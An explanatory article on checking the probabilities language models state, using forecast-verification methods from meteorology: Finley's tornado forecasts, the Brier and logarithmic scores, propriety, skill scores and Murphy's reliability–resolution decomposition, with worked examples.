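# Checking the probabilities that language models state with methods from weather forecasting

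## What a stated probability is and what makes a forecast good

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often attach a probability to a claim about either the world ("70% likely to pass") or their own answer ("I am 90% sure"). Meteorologists have argued since the 1880s about how to check forecasts against outcomes, and their methods apply to a model's probabilities with little change.

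*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a typical example of a stated probability. Its author asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch, which takes a language model through a long research process, whether US respiratory infections such as the common cold would fall by half by 2040. After five minutes, the system put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

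The author then wondered whether the figure was true and said that ideally one would wait until 2040 to see, but the outcome would not settle the question. If infections have not halved by then, that result is consistent with 7%, but also with 8.8% or 40%. If they have halved, 7% could still be right, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. The near-agreement of three forecasters is only slightly reassuring, since all three may have relied on the same evidence.

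A stated probability of 70% has the same problem. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982), a review of research on how people judge probabilities, starts from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's subjectivist view that a probability is a degree of belief, with no correct value in the world to compare it with. If someone gives a proposition a probability of .7 and it turns out to be false, that doesn't show they made a mistake, but they clearly made one if they gave .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 were true.

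Real collections are smaller, and the strength of the evidence depends on their size. Suppose a model gives 70% to each of ten unrelated claims and five come true. If 70% was the right probability, five or fewer would come true about 15% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the model's forecasts are off. If 50 out of 100 come true, the chance of a result that low is about two in 100,000. These calculations assume that the claims are unrelated, and a hundred claims that all depend on one election provide closer to one claim's worth of evidence than a hundred.

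A forecaster is calibrated (meteorologists usually say "reliable") if their 70% claims come true 70% of the time, their 20% claims come true 20% of the time, and so on. Only a collection of claims can have this property, and it is a weaker requirement than it may seem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that gives 0.7 to every answer and gets 70% of its answers right is perfectly calibrated. Its probabilities don't help a reader find the wrong 30%, because every answer has the same one.

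That 70% is the base rate, the share of claims in a set that turn out true. Meteorologists call it climatology, because for weather it is calculated from long records. If rain falls on 30% of April days in a town, anyone can forecast a 30% chance of rain for an April day there without checking that day's conditions. A forecaster has to do better than that to show skill.

### Numbers that look alike

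FutureSearch's 7%, on whether colds will halve, is an event forecast, a stated probability about something in the world whose outcome does not depend on the model. Any number of forecasters can therefore answer the same questions and be judged against the same outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports one such contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, in which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

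An answer confidence is the probability a model states that its own answer is correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may reply "Canberra, 95%". Because the model chooses the answer, it affects whether the claim "this answer is correct" is true, and the base rate is the model's own accuracy. Two models that answer the same hundred questions therefore produce two different sets of claims, and the more accurate model has the higher base rate regardless of the percentages it states.

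*Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, treats answer confidence as a kind of self-description, in which the model estimates how well it will do. In the version it develops, the model gives this estimate before answering, and the score compares the estimate with how often the model is correct over repeated attempts at the same question. The model cannot compute that frequency from its own outputs alone, because the correct answers have to come from outside. Confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's.

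Event forecasts and answer confidences are both numbers written in text. Researchers also use "confidence" for two other quantities, and mixing up these meanings causes much confusion.

One is the next-word probability. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these along an answer made of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_T$, given the question $q$, yields the probability of the whole answer:

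$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

Researchers often take the $T$-th root so that they can compare long answers with short ones. With or without the root, the result measures how likely the model is to write those particular words. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that the phrase "Confidence: 80%" is itself a sequence of tokens. When it reaches the number, a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to writing "80" and 0.3 to writing "90". The reader doesn't see these probabilities, and they aren't claims about whether the answer is right.

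The other quantity is agreement among repeated samples. To measure it, one asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculates the share of replies that match the most common one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. But a stable answer can still be wrong, since a model that learned a wrong date from its training data may well repeat it all ten times.

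These signals give different results in practice. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of them on the same 50 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement among samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for confidence stated in text and 0.19 for P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word after it is shown its own answer. But stated confidence did best on a measure of how many errors remain as the least confident answers are discarded, scoring 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement, where lower is better. With only 50 questions, all of these differences are uncertain. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the stated numbers were nearly useless because only 3 of the 50 cases yielded a readable figure, and those figures hardly varied, averaging 0.92.

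Larger comparisons have not shown one method to be consistently best either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and one in which agreement did better than stated confidence. It adds that the ranking can change with how one measures, even when the answers stay the same. A result about token probabilities is therefore weak evidence about the percentages in the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that users, and programs that take a model's output as input, usually see only the text. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

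### How meteorologists came to the problem

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Each forecast called conditions favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Finley published the results that July, with a success rate above 95%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy reconstructed the episode a century later, and Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the forecasts like this:

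| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions (28 + 2,680), or 96.6%. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who ruled out tornadoes every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat predicting a tornado and predicting none as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

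Still, Finley's forecasts clearly had some skill. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his all-clears, against a base rate of 1.8%. Gilbert tried to measure this skill by subtracting the hits expected by chance, which number fewer than two for a hundred warnings issued at random, and got a score of 0.216, where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had caught, 55%, subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he had raised a false alarm, 2.6%, and got 0.523. A forecaster who never warns gets zero on both scores.

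Part of Finley's trouble was that he could only forecast yes or no. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, observes that a yes/no forecast amounts to a probability forecast restricted to 1 and 0. On that reading, Finley gave a probability of 1 a hundred times and was right 28 times. If he had given a probability of 28% in those hundred warnings instead, they would have been well calibrated, and the probability would have been far above the base rate.

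Astral Codex Ten raised Gilbert's objection again in 2026, noting that a forecaster with a perfect record on whether the sun will rise has shown no skill. It concluded that forecasters can only be compared with each other. This is slightly too strong, because a forecaster can always be compared with a constant forecast of the base rate once the outcomes are known.

Probabilities solved Finley's problem and raised another, because a forecaster who knows the scoring system can choose probabilities to improve the score rather than state the ones they believe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. Brier proposed a score that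 is in essence the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Brier's original scale runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, twice the range of the usual modern version. In a worked example with rain on three days out of ten, the forecasts scored 0.19 and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42. Brier also grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability, as the puzzle about single outcomes requires. Rain became more frequent as the stated probabilities rose, but it followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

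In 1965 the US weather service began to add rain probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide. According to Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, the probabilities were meant to let forecasters express their uncertainty and to give people the information they need to make decisions. Forecasters and the public both resisted at first. There was also confusion about what the probabilities meant. Officially, "30%" was the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at a point, averaged over the forecast area. Some readers may have thought it was the chance of rain anywhere in the area, or the share of the area that would get wet, and a survey of almost 700 forecasters showed that forecasters often used their own definitions as well. In an experiment in St Louis, 14 forecasters gave probabilities for rain somewhere in the area and for rain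 at one particular gauge. In 7.7% of cases the probability for the area was lower than the one for the gauge, which is inconsistent because any rain at the gauge is also rain in the area.

The human forecaster gave a range of 5 to 10% on the common cold because the question was ambiguous, and nobody can grade that answer until the wording is fixed. The same problem can affect a probability that a language model states.

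*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported American results indicating that, despite the muddle, forecasters could state such probabilities reliably for both rain and temperature. It probably helped that weather forecasters learn the outcome within a day or so, hundreds of times a year.

### Consistency, quality and value

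By 1993 it was fairly clear that people meant different things when they called a forecast "good". *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three meanings.

A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's own judgment. For example, a forecaster who thinks rain is 40% likely might announce 70% because the public minds carrying an unneeded umbrella less than getting soaked. That forecast is inconsistent whether or not it rains. Forecasters also commonly leave out their uncertainty, which Murphy, as quoted by Brown, called "an extreme form of inconsistency".

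Forecasters have full control over the consistency of their forecasts, but it is very hard for anyone else to check. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, had 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City with the matching observations, but could conclude nothing about consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. Consistency is even harder to check for a language model, because it is unclear what would count as the judgement behind the stated probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, handle this by treating the reported probability as something they can observe, without assuming that it reflects what the model "truly" believes.

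Quality is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Murphy split it into nine or ten aspects, depending on the summary. One aspect is calibration. Forecasts of 20% are calibrated if it rains on a fifth of the days they were made for. Another is whether the forecaster can tell rainy days from dry ones, and the constant 30% forecast is the same for both. A forecast can do well on one aspect and badly on another. Brooks and Doswell give the example of forecasting the yearly average temperature every day. The errors cancel out over the year, so the forecast has no bias, but it is wrong most of the time.

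Value is the benefit someone gets from using the forecast to make a decision. The forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives an example of quality without value. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right, but nobody changes their plans because of it. Conversely, a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, yet can still be very useful to the forecaster writing the public bulletin.

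CAWCR also suggests that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences. This gives up consistency to gain value, which seems unnecessary when forecasts are stated as probabilities. A forecaster who thinks fog is 10% likely can state 10%, and an airport for which a miss would be ruinous can choose to prepare at that probability. A forecaster who inflates the number makes the airport's decision for it and misleads everyone else who reads the forecast.

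For language models, honesty corresponds to consistency, calibration is part of quality, and usefulness corresponds to value. Most published measurements are of quality, because outcomes are the easiest data to collect. But a forecast can be good in one of these ways without being good in the others. A forecaster can sincerely believe 90% and be right 60% of the time, and one who withholds what they know and states the base rate every day can be perfectly calibrated. We still need to work out how far evidence about one kind of goodness is evidence about the other two.

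## The Brier score and its three parts

Suppose two language models assign probabilities to the same 1,000 claims, 300 of which are true. Model A uses only 20% and 40%, and model B uses only 5% and 90%.

| Model | Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.40 | 500 | 200 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.05 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |

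Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is overconfident at both ends, since the claims it gives 5% are true 10% of the time and those it gives 90% are true only 60% of the time. But B separates true claims from false ones much better. Its higher-probability group contains 240 of the 300 true claims, while A's contains 200 despite being larger.

The Brier score combines both merits in one number. For $N$ claims with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $x_i$ (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), it is the mean squared difference

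$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Saying 90% costs 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original scale doubles these values.)

Among A's 20% claims, the 100 true ones each add 0.64 to its total squared error and the 400 false ones each add 0.04, for a sum of 80. Its 40% claims add another 120, so A scores 200/1,000 = 0.20. B's 5% claims add 55.5 to its total. Its 90% claims add 132, nearly all of it from the 160 that were false. B therefore scores 187.5/1,000 = 0.1875, which is better than A's score even though B is worse calibrated.

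### Why honest reports score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability $q$ and reports $p$. The forecaster expects to pay $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-q$. The expected score is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last step adds and subtracts $q^2$. The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting exactly $q$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, or strictly proper if no report other than the honest one does as well. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give this proof to justify using the Brier score in a benchmark for AI forecasters.

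The formula also shows how much misreporting worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 90% or 50% instead, they expect 0.25 in either case, because both reports are 20 points away from what they believe.

Propriety concerns the forecaster's own belief, $q$. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that people sometimes misleadingly call $q$ the true probability, although two forecasters can have different $q$ for the same event. A forecaster who honestly reports poor beliefs will still get a poor score, and the proof shows only that they couldn't have expected a better one by reporting a different probability.

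It also assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, which is often untrue in a contest. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place near the end have a reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe, because they need a lucky result to overtake the leader. MacKay once led with a few games to go and switched to much more cautious numbers, which turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers'. Entrants have the same reason to exaggerate on any leaderboard where only first place counts, including one for language models. MacKay concludes that a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score, and that a bonus for passing a threshold would spoil the incentive to state honest probabilities.

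With answer confidence, the model influences $q$ because it chooses the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) applies the Brier score to questions with four options. A model that guesses at random and states 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. One that is right half the time and states 50% has an expected score of 0.25, which is worse, even though it is more accurate and just as honest. A model could even get a perfect score by deliberately choosing a wrong option and stating 0%. Because the Brier score gives models no incentive to choose the right answer, only to state an honest probability for the one they chose, anyone using it to compare models also needs to know their accuracy.

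### Two alternatives to squaring

Squaring the error may look arbitrary, and the absolute difference between probability and outcome seems simpler. But its expected value is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its lowest point is at one end of the scale. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the forecaster should therefore report 1 whenever $q$ is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. On the 1,000 claims, a model that always stated 0% would have a mean absolute error of 0.30, lower than the 0.40 of the perfectly calibrated model A. Gilbert made a similar complaint about Finley's tornado forecasts. Paying experts in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome is equivalent to this rule, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*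 (2024) notes that it is improper too.

The logarithmic score is the main proper alternative. A forecaster pays $-\ln p$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is false, so the expected cost is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero exactly when $p = q$. The two scores differ most in what they charge for confident errors:

| Probability stated for a false claim | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
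|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens therefore gets the worst possible logarithmic score, however good the rest of the record is. Some people see this as a defect, but MacKay replies that such a penalty is sometimes appropriate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet.

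Brier warned that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Language models state certainties too. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well several models predicted whether large cancer drug trials would be completed, and a DeepSeek model answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223. The other 15% of trials can have contributed at most 0.15 to that score, so the model must have been certain and wrong on at least 7% of all trials, which would make its logarithmic score infinite.

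The scores also differ for rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 1%, and a forecaster says 0.01%. The expected Brier score rises by only about 0.0001, and it rises by the same amount if the two probabilities are swapped. The logarithmic score rises by 0.036 for the understatement and by 0.0095 for the overstatement. This fits a result in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), that the logarithmic score penalises errors less when they are towards more uncertainty, whereas the Brier score penalises both directions equally. If the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, as it may for a catastrophic accident, the Brier score is a poor measure. For everyday claims its small penalties are an advantage, because a few careless extreme forecasts don't dominate the overall score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used both scores, among others, as training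 rewards for language models.

### Skill relative to the base rate

A Brier score of 0.20 means little on its own. When 30% of claims are true, stating the base rate every time scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so 0.20 is a slight improvement. When 2% are true, stating the base rate scores about 0.02 and 0.20 is dreadful. The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{reference}}}$$

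The reference is usually the base rate. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the reference has a negative skill. Model A's skill is 0.05 and model B's is 0.11.

The choice of reference matters because unskilled forecasts don't all score the same. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on the 1,000 claims and always saying 30% scores 0.21, though neither requires any knowledge of the individual claims. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that any proper score that averages over separate forecasts gives different scores to different unskilled forecasts. They suggest that a forecaster should have to beat the best unskilled forecast to be credited with skill.

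Language models don't always beat the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six Claude and Qwen models only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On questions settled from the end of June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for the base rate, which is a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. The smallest Qwen model did worse than the base rate, scoring 0.234, a skill of −0.08. All six models are old and none could search for news, so these figures are a poor guide to current forecasting systems.

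Dividing by the reference can weaken propriety. If the base rate comes from other data, the reference is a fixed number, and honest reports still have the best expected skill. But researchers usually take the base rate from the claims they are scoring, as Li and colleagues did, so the reference depends on the outcomes.

If a forecaster believes that ten unrelated claims are each 30% likely and three come true, the reference score is 0.21. If only one does, it is 0.09, and the same squared error lowers the skill score more than twice as much. The forecaster therefore maximizes the expected skill score by giving extra weight to the cases in which few claims come true and shading the forecasts down. Excluding the cases in which all ten outcomes agree, where the skill score is undefined, the best report is about 27%. With $n$ claims the shift is roughly $(1-2q)/n$, so with 100 claims the best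 report is 29.6%. In a 1973 paper on hedging, Murphy similarly found that this kind of skill score is approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more. The problem is negligible for a benchmark with thousands of questions, and it doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because they share a reference score.

### Murphy's identity

B beats A on both the Brier score and skill, but neither number shows why. Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into two parts in 1963, and Murphy split it into three in 1973. The derivation uses little more than the algebra of the propriety proof.

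Put all claims with the same stated probability into one group. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the claims, with stated probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $o_k$. Within the group, a share $o_k$ of the claims is true and costs $(1-p_k)^2$ each, and the rest cost $p_k^2$ each. This is the expression from the proof with $o_k$ in place of $q$, so the group's mean score is

$$o_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-o_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

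Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

In Sanders's version, the first sum compares the forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened. The second is the score the forecaster would have received by stating each group's observed frequency.

To split the second sum, write $\bar o$ for the base rate, which is the weighted average of the $o_k$. The second sum equals $\bar o - \sum_k w_k o_k^2$. The spread of the group frequencies around the base rate is

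$$\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2 = \sum_k w_k o_k^2 - \bar o^2$$

Solving this for $\sum_k w_k o_k^2$ and substituting turns the second sum into $\bar o(1-\bar o) - \sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2$. The result is Murphy's identity:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty term}}$$

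Reliability error is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures how much the forecaster's groups of claims differ in how often the claims come true, and it is zero for someone who states the same probability every time. The uncertainty term is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate.

Many papers call the first part, reliability error, simply "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) uses the newer names "miscalibration" for reliability error and "discrimination" for resolution.

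For model A, stated and observed frequencies agree, so its reliability error is zero. Both its groups lie 0.1 from the base rate of 0.3, so its resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. For model B,

$$\text{reliability error} = 0.6(0.05-0.1)^2 + 0.4(0.9-0.6)^2 = 0.0015 + 0.036 = 0.0375$$

$$\text{resolution} = 0.6(0.1-0.3)^2 + 0.4(0.6-0.3)^2 = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06$$

| | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score | Skill |
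|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Model A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.0375 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1875 | 0.11 |
| Model B, relabelled | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Poor calibration adds 0.0375 to B's score, but B's resolution is 0.05 higher than A's. The last row shows B after recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with how often claims given that probability came true in the past. B's 5% becomes 10% and its 90% becomes 60%. This lowers B's score to 0.15 without any new knowledge about the claims, but it works only if B's future 90% claims keep coming true about 60% of the time.

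A reader who takes the numbers at face value may still do better with A, because events that A gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. If the same reader relies on B's 90% forecasts, they will be wrong far more often than they expect. But someone who has B's track record can use it to correct B's numbers, whereas relabelling A's forecasts can't make them more informative.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets reliability error and resolution as differences between Brier scores. For B, the original forecasts score 0.1875, the recalibrated forecasts 0.15 and the base rate 0.21. Reliability error is how much recalibration would lower the score (0.1875 − 0.15), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate (0.21 − 0.15).

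DeepSeek's cancer-trial forecasts are a more extreme version of model B. They scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 that a forecaster with no skill would get by always stating the base rate. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to turn stated probabilities into more realistic ones, improved the score to 0.148. On Siegert's reading, that drop of about 0.075 was DeepSeek's reliability error, which had outweighed a good deal of resolution in the original score.

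People can also improve their reliability without much change in their resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. One group practised while seeing the cautious probabilities of an AI classifier. In a later test without the AI, this group's reliability error had fallen from 0.063 to about 0.04. Its resolution had risen by 0.01, not clearly more than in groups that had seen other displays. The group seems mainly to have learned to give less extreme probabilities, and not so much to recognise the cells.

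Resolution does not depend on the probability stated for each group. If a model assigned 0% to every true claim and 100% to every false one, it would have the highest possible resolution, equal to the uncertainty term. It would also have a reliability error of 1 and the worst possible Brier score. Anyone who noticed the pattern could get perfect forecasts by subtracting each probability from 100%.

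The Brier score mixes all three parts, so it does not measure calibration alone. *ConfidenceBench* states that lower values indicate better calibration, but models A and B are a counterexample. Changes in the score over time are also easy to misread. In the Polymarket study, Claude Opus scored 0.207 on questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.193 on those settled from the end of June 2025. The score improved because reliability error fell from 0.023 to 0.012 and the uncertainty term, which does not depend on the model, fell from 0.233 to 0.215. Resolution got worse, falling from 0.048 to 0.034, so the better score does not show that Opus predicted new events better than ones it might have read about in training.

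When models forecast the same events, the uncertainty term is the same for all of them, so it cancels out of any comparison. When models state their confidence in their own answers, the term depends on each model's accuracy. It therefore stays in a comparison between two models with different accuracy, and can easily outweigh the other parts. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies Murphy's identity to models' assessments of their own answers, and leaves the uncertainty term out when it compares different kinds of self-assessment, since these all concern the same answers.

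### When unequal forecasts share a bin

Murphy's identity is exact if all the claims in each group have the same stated probability. When a forecaster uses many different probabilities, each group has too few claims to give a steady frequency, so researchers usually sort the probabilities into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and use the average forecast in each bin as $p_k$. The three parts then may not add up to the Brier score.

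Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing. The mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Applied to the errors $f - o$ in one bin, where $f$ is a stated probability and $o$ an outcome, this gives

$$\text{mean of }(f-o)^2 = (\bar f - \bar o_k)^2 + \text{Var}(o) + \text{Var}(f) - 2\,\text{Cov}(f,o)$$

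Here $\bar f$ and $\bar o_k$ are the bin's average forecast and observed frequency. Averaged over all bins, the squared difference gives the reliability error and $\text{Var}(o)$ gives the uncertainty term minus resolution, as before. The other two terms are new. The within-bin variance, $\text{Var}(f)$, measures how much the forecasts in a bin differ from each other. The within-bin covariance, for which the paper includes the factor of 2, measures whether the higher forecasts in a bin went to the claims that came true. The full identity is

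$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty term} + \text{within-bin variance} - \text{within-bin covariance}$$

For example, if an analyst sorts Model A's forecasts into two bins, below 50% and above, they all land in the lower bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 30%. Reliability error and resolution are then both zero, and the three parts add up to 0.21, although A's score is 0.20. The analyst would conclude that A has no skill. Adding the within-bin variance (0.01) and subtracting the covariance term (0.02) gives the correct score of 0.20.

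Stephenson and colleagues found the same problem in 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the sum of the three parts exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25%. With ten bins, the extra terms were small. The extra terms can also nearly cancel, as in Siegert's example of 27 European summers sorted into five bins, where each term was about 0.003 but the mismatch was only 0.00007.

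Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms to resolution, which restores model A's correct value of 0.01. Siegert calculates the parts as differences between scores, which puts the extra terms into reliability error instead. With all of model A's forecasts in a single bin, the reliability error is then −0.01, because recalibrating every forecast to 30% makes the score worse. Siegert suggests keeping the original forecasts whenever recalibration doesn't help. Stephenson's choice seems more natural here, since the coarse bins discard the information that separates A's 20% claims from its 40% claims. If a model states only round numbers, an analyst can avoid the issue by giving each number its own group, though small groups bring sampling error.

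J. Frank Yates published another decomposition in 1982 that needs no bins. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, arranges it into three penalties: one for forecasts that vary more or less than the outcomes do, one for imperfect correlation with the outcomes, and one for a wrong average. Model B's average forecast is 39%, but only 30% of claims are true. This overall bias accounts for 0.0081 of its Brier score, so most of B's reliability error comes from overconfidence at both ends. Model A's variation penalty is 0.128 because its forecasts of 20% and 40% vary less than outcomes of 0 and 1. Since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can receive a large variation penalty, these parts are less suitable for separating calibration from resolution.

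### The same split for every proper score

The squared error makes the algebra easy, but the three parts don't depend on it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, and credits Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg with the result for yes/no events. Two quantities replace the squares. The entropy $e(q)$ is the expected score of someone who states $q$ when $q$ is correct. The divergence $d(p,q)$ is the extra cost of stating $p$ when $q$ is correct, and propriety guarantees that it is never negative. The average score is then

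$$\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,d(p_k,o_k)}_{\text{reliability error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,d(\bar o,o_k)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{e(\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty term}}$$

For the Brier score, $e(q) = q(1-q)$ and $d(p,q) = (p-q)^2$, which gives Murphy's identity back. For the logarithmic score, $e$ is the entropy of information theory and $d$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The 1,000 claims then look like this:

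| | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.024 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
| Model B | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.601 |
| Model B, relabelled | 0 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.464 |

B beats A on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score, which penalizes B's confident errors so heavily that it barely improves on the base rate. Both scores are proper, so propriety can't settle which model is better; that depends on how large the penalty for a confident error should be.

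Once B's numbers are relabelled, however, B does at least as well as A whichever proper score is used. Suppose someone who has only B's forecasts picks 400 of its 5% claims and 100 of its 90% claims at random, and gives them all a probability of 20%. On average, 40 + 60 = 100 of these 500 claims are true. The person gives the remaining 500 claims a probability of 40%, and on average 200 of them are true. This reproduces model A's record. Bröcker calls a forecaster "sufficient" for another if its forecasts can be used to imitate the other's in this way, and proves that the sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution under every proper score. If A scores better than B over a long run, its whole lead must therefore come from B's reliability error.

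## How to draw and read a reliability diagram

Reliability error measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the observed frequencies overall. A reliability diagram shows which probabilities are too high and which are too low.

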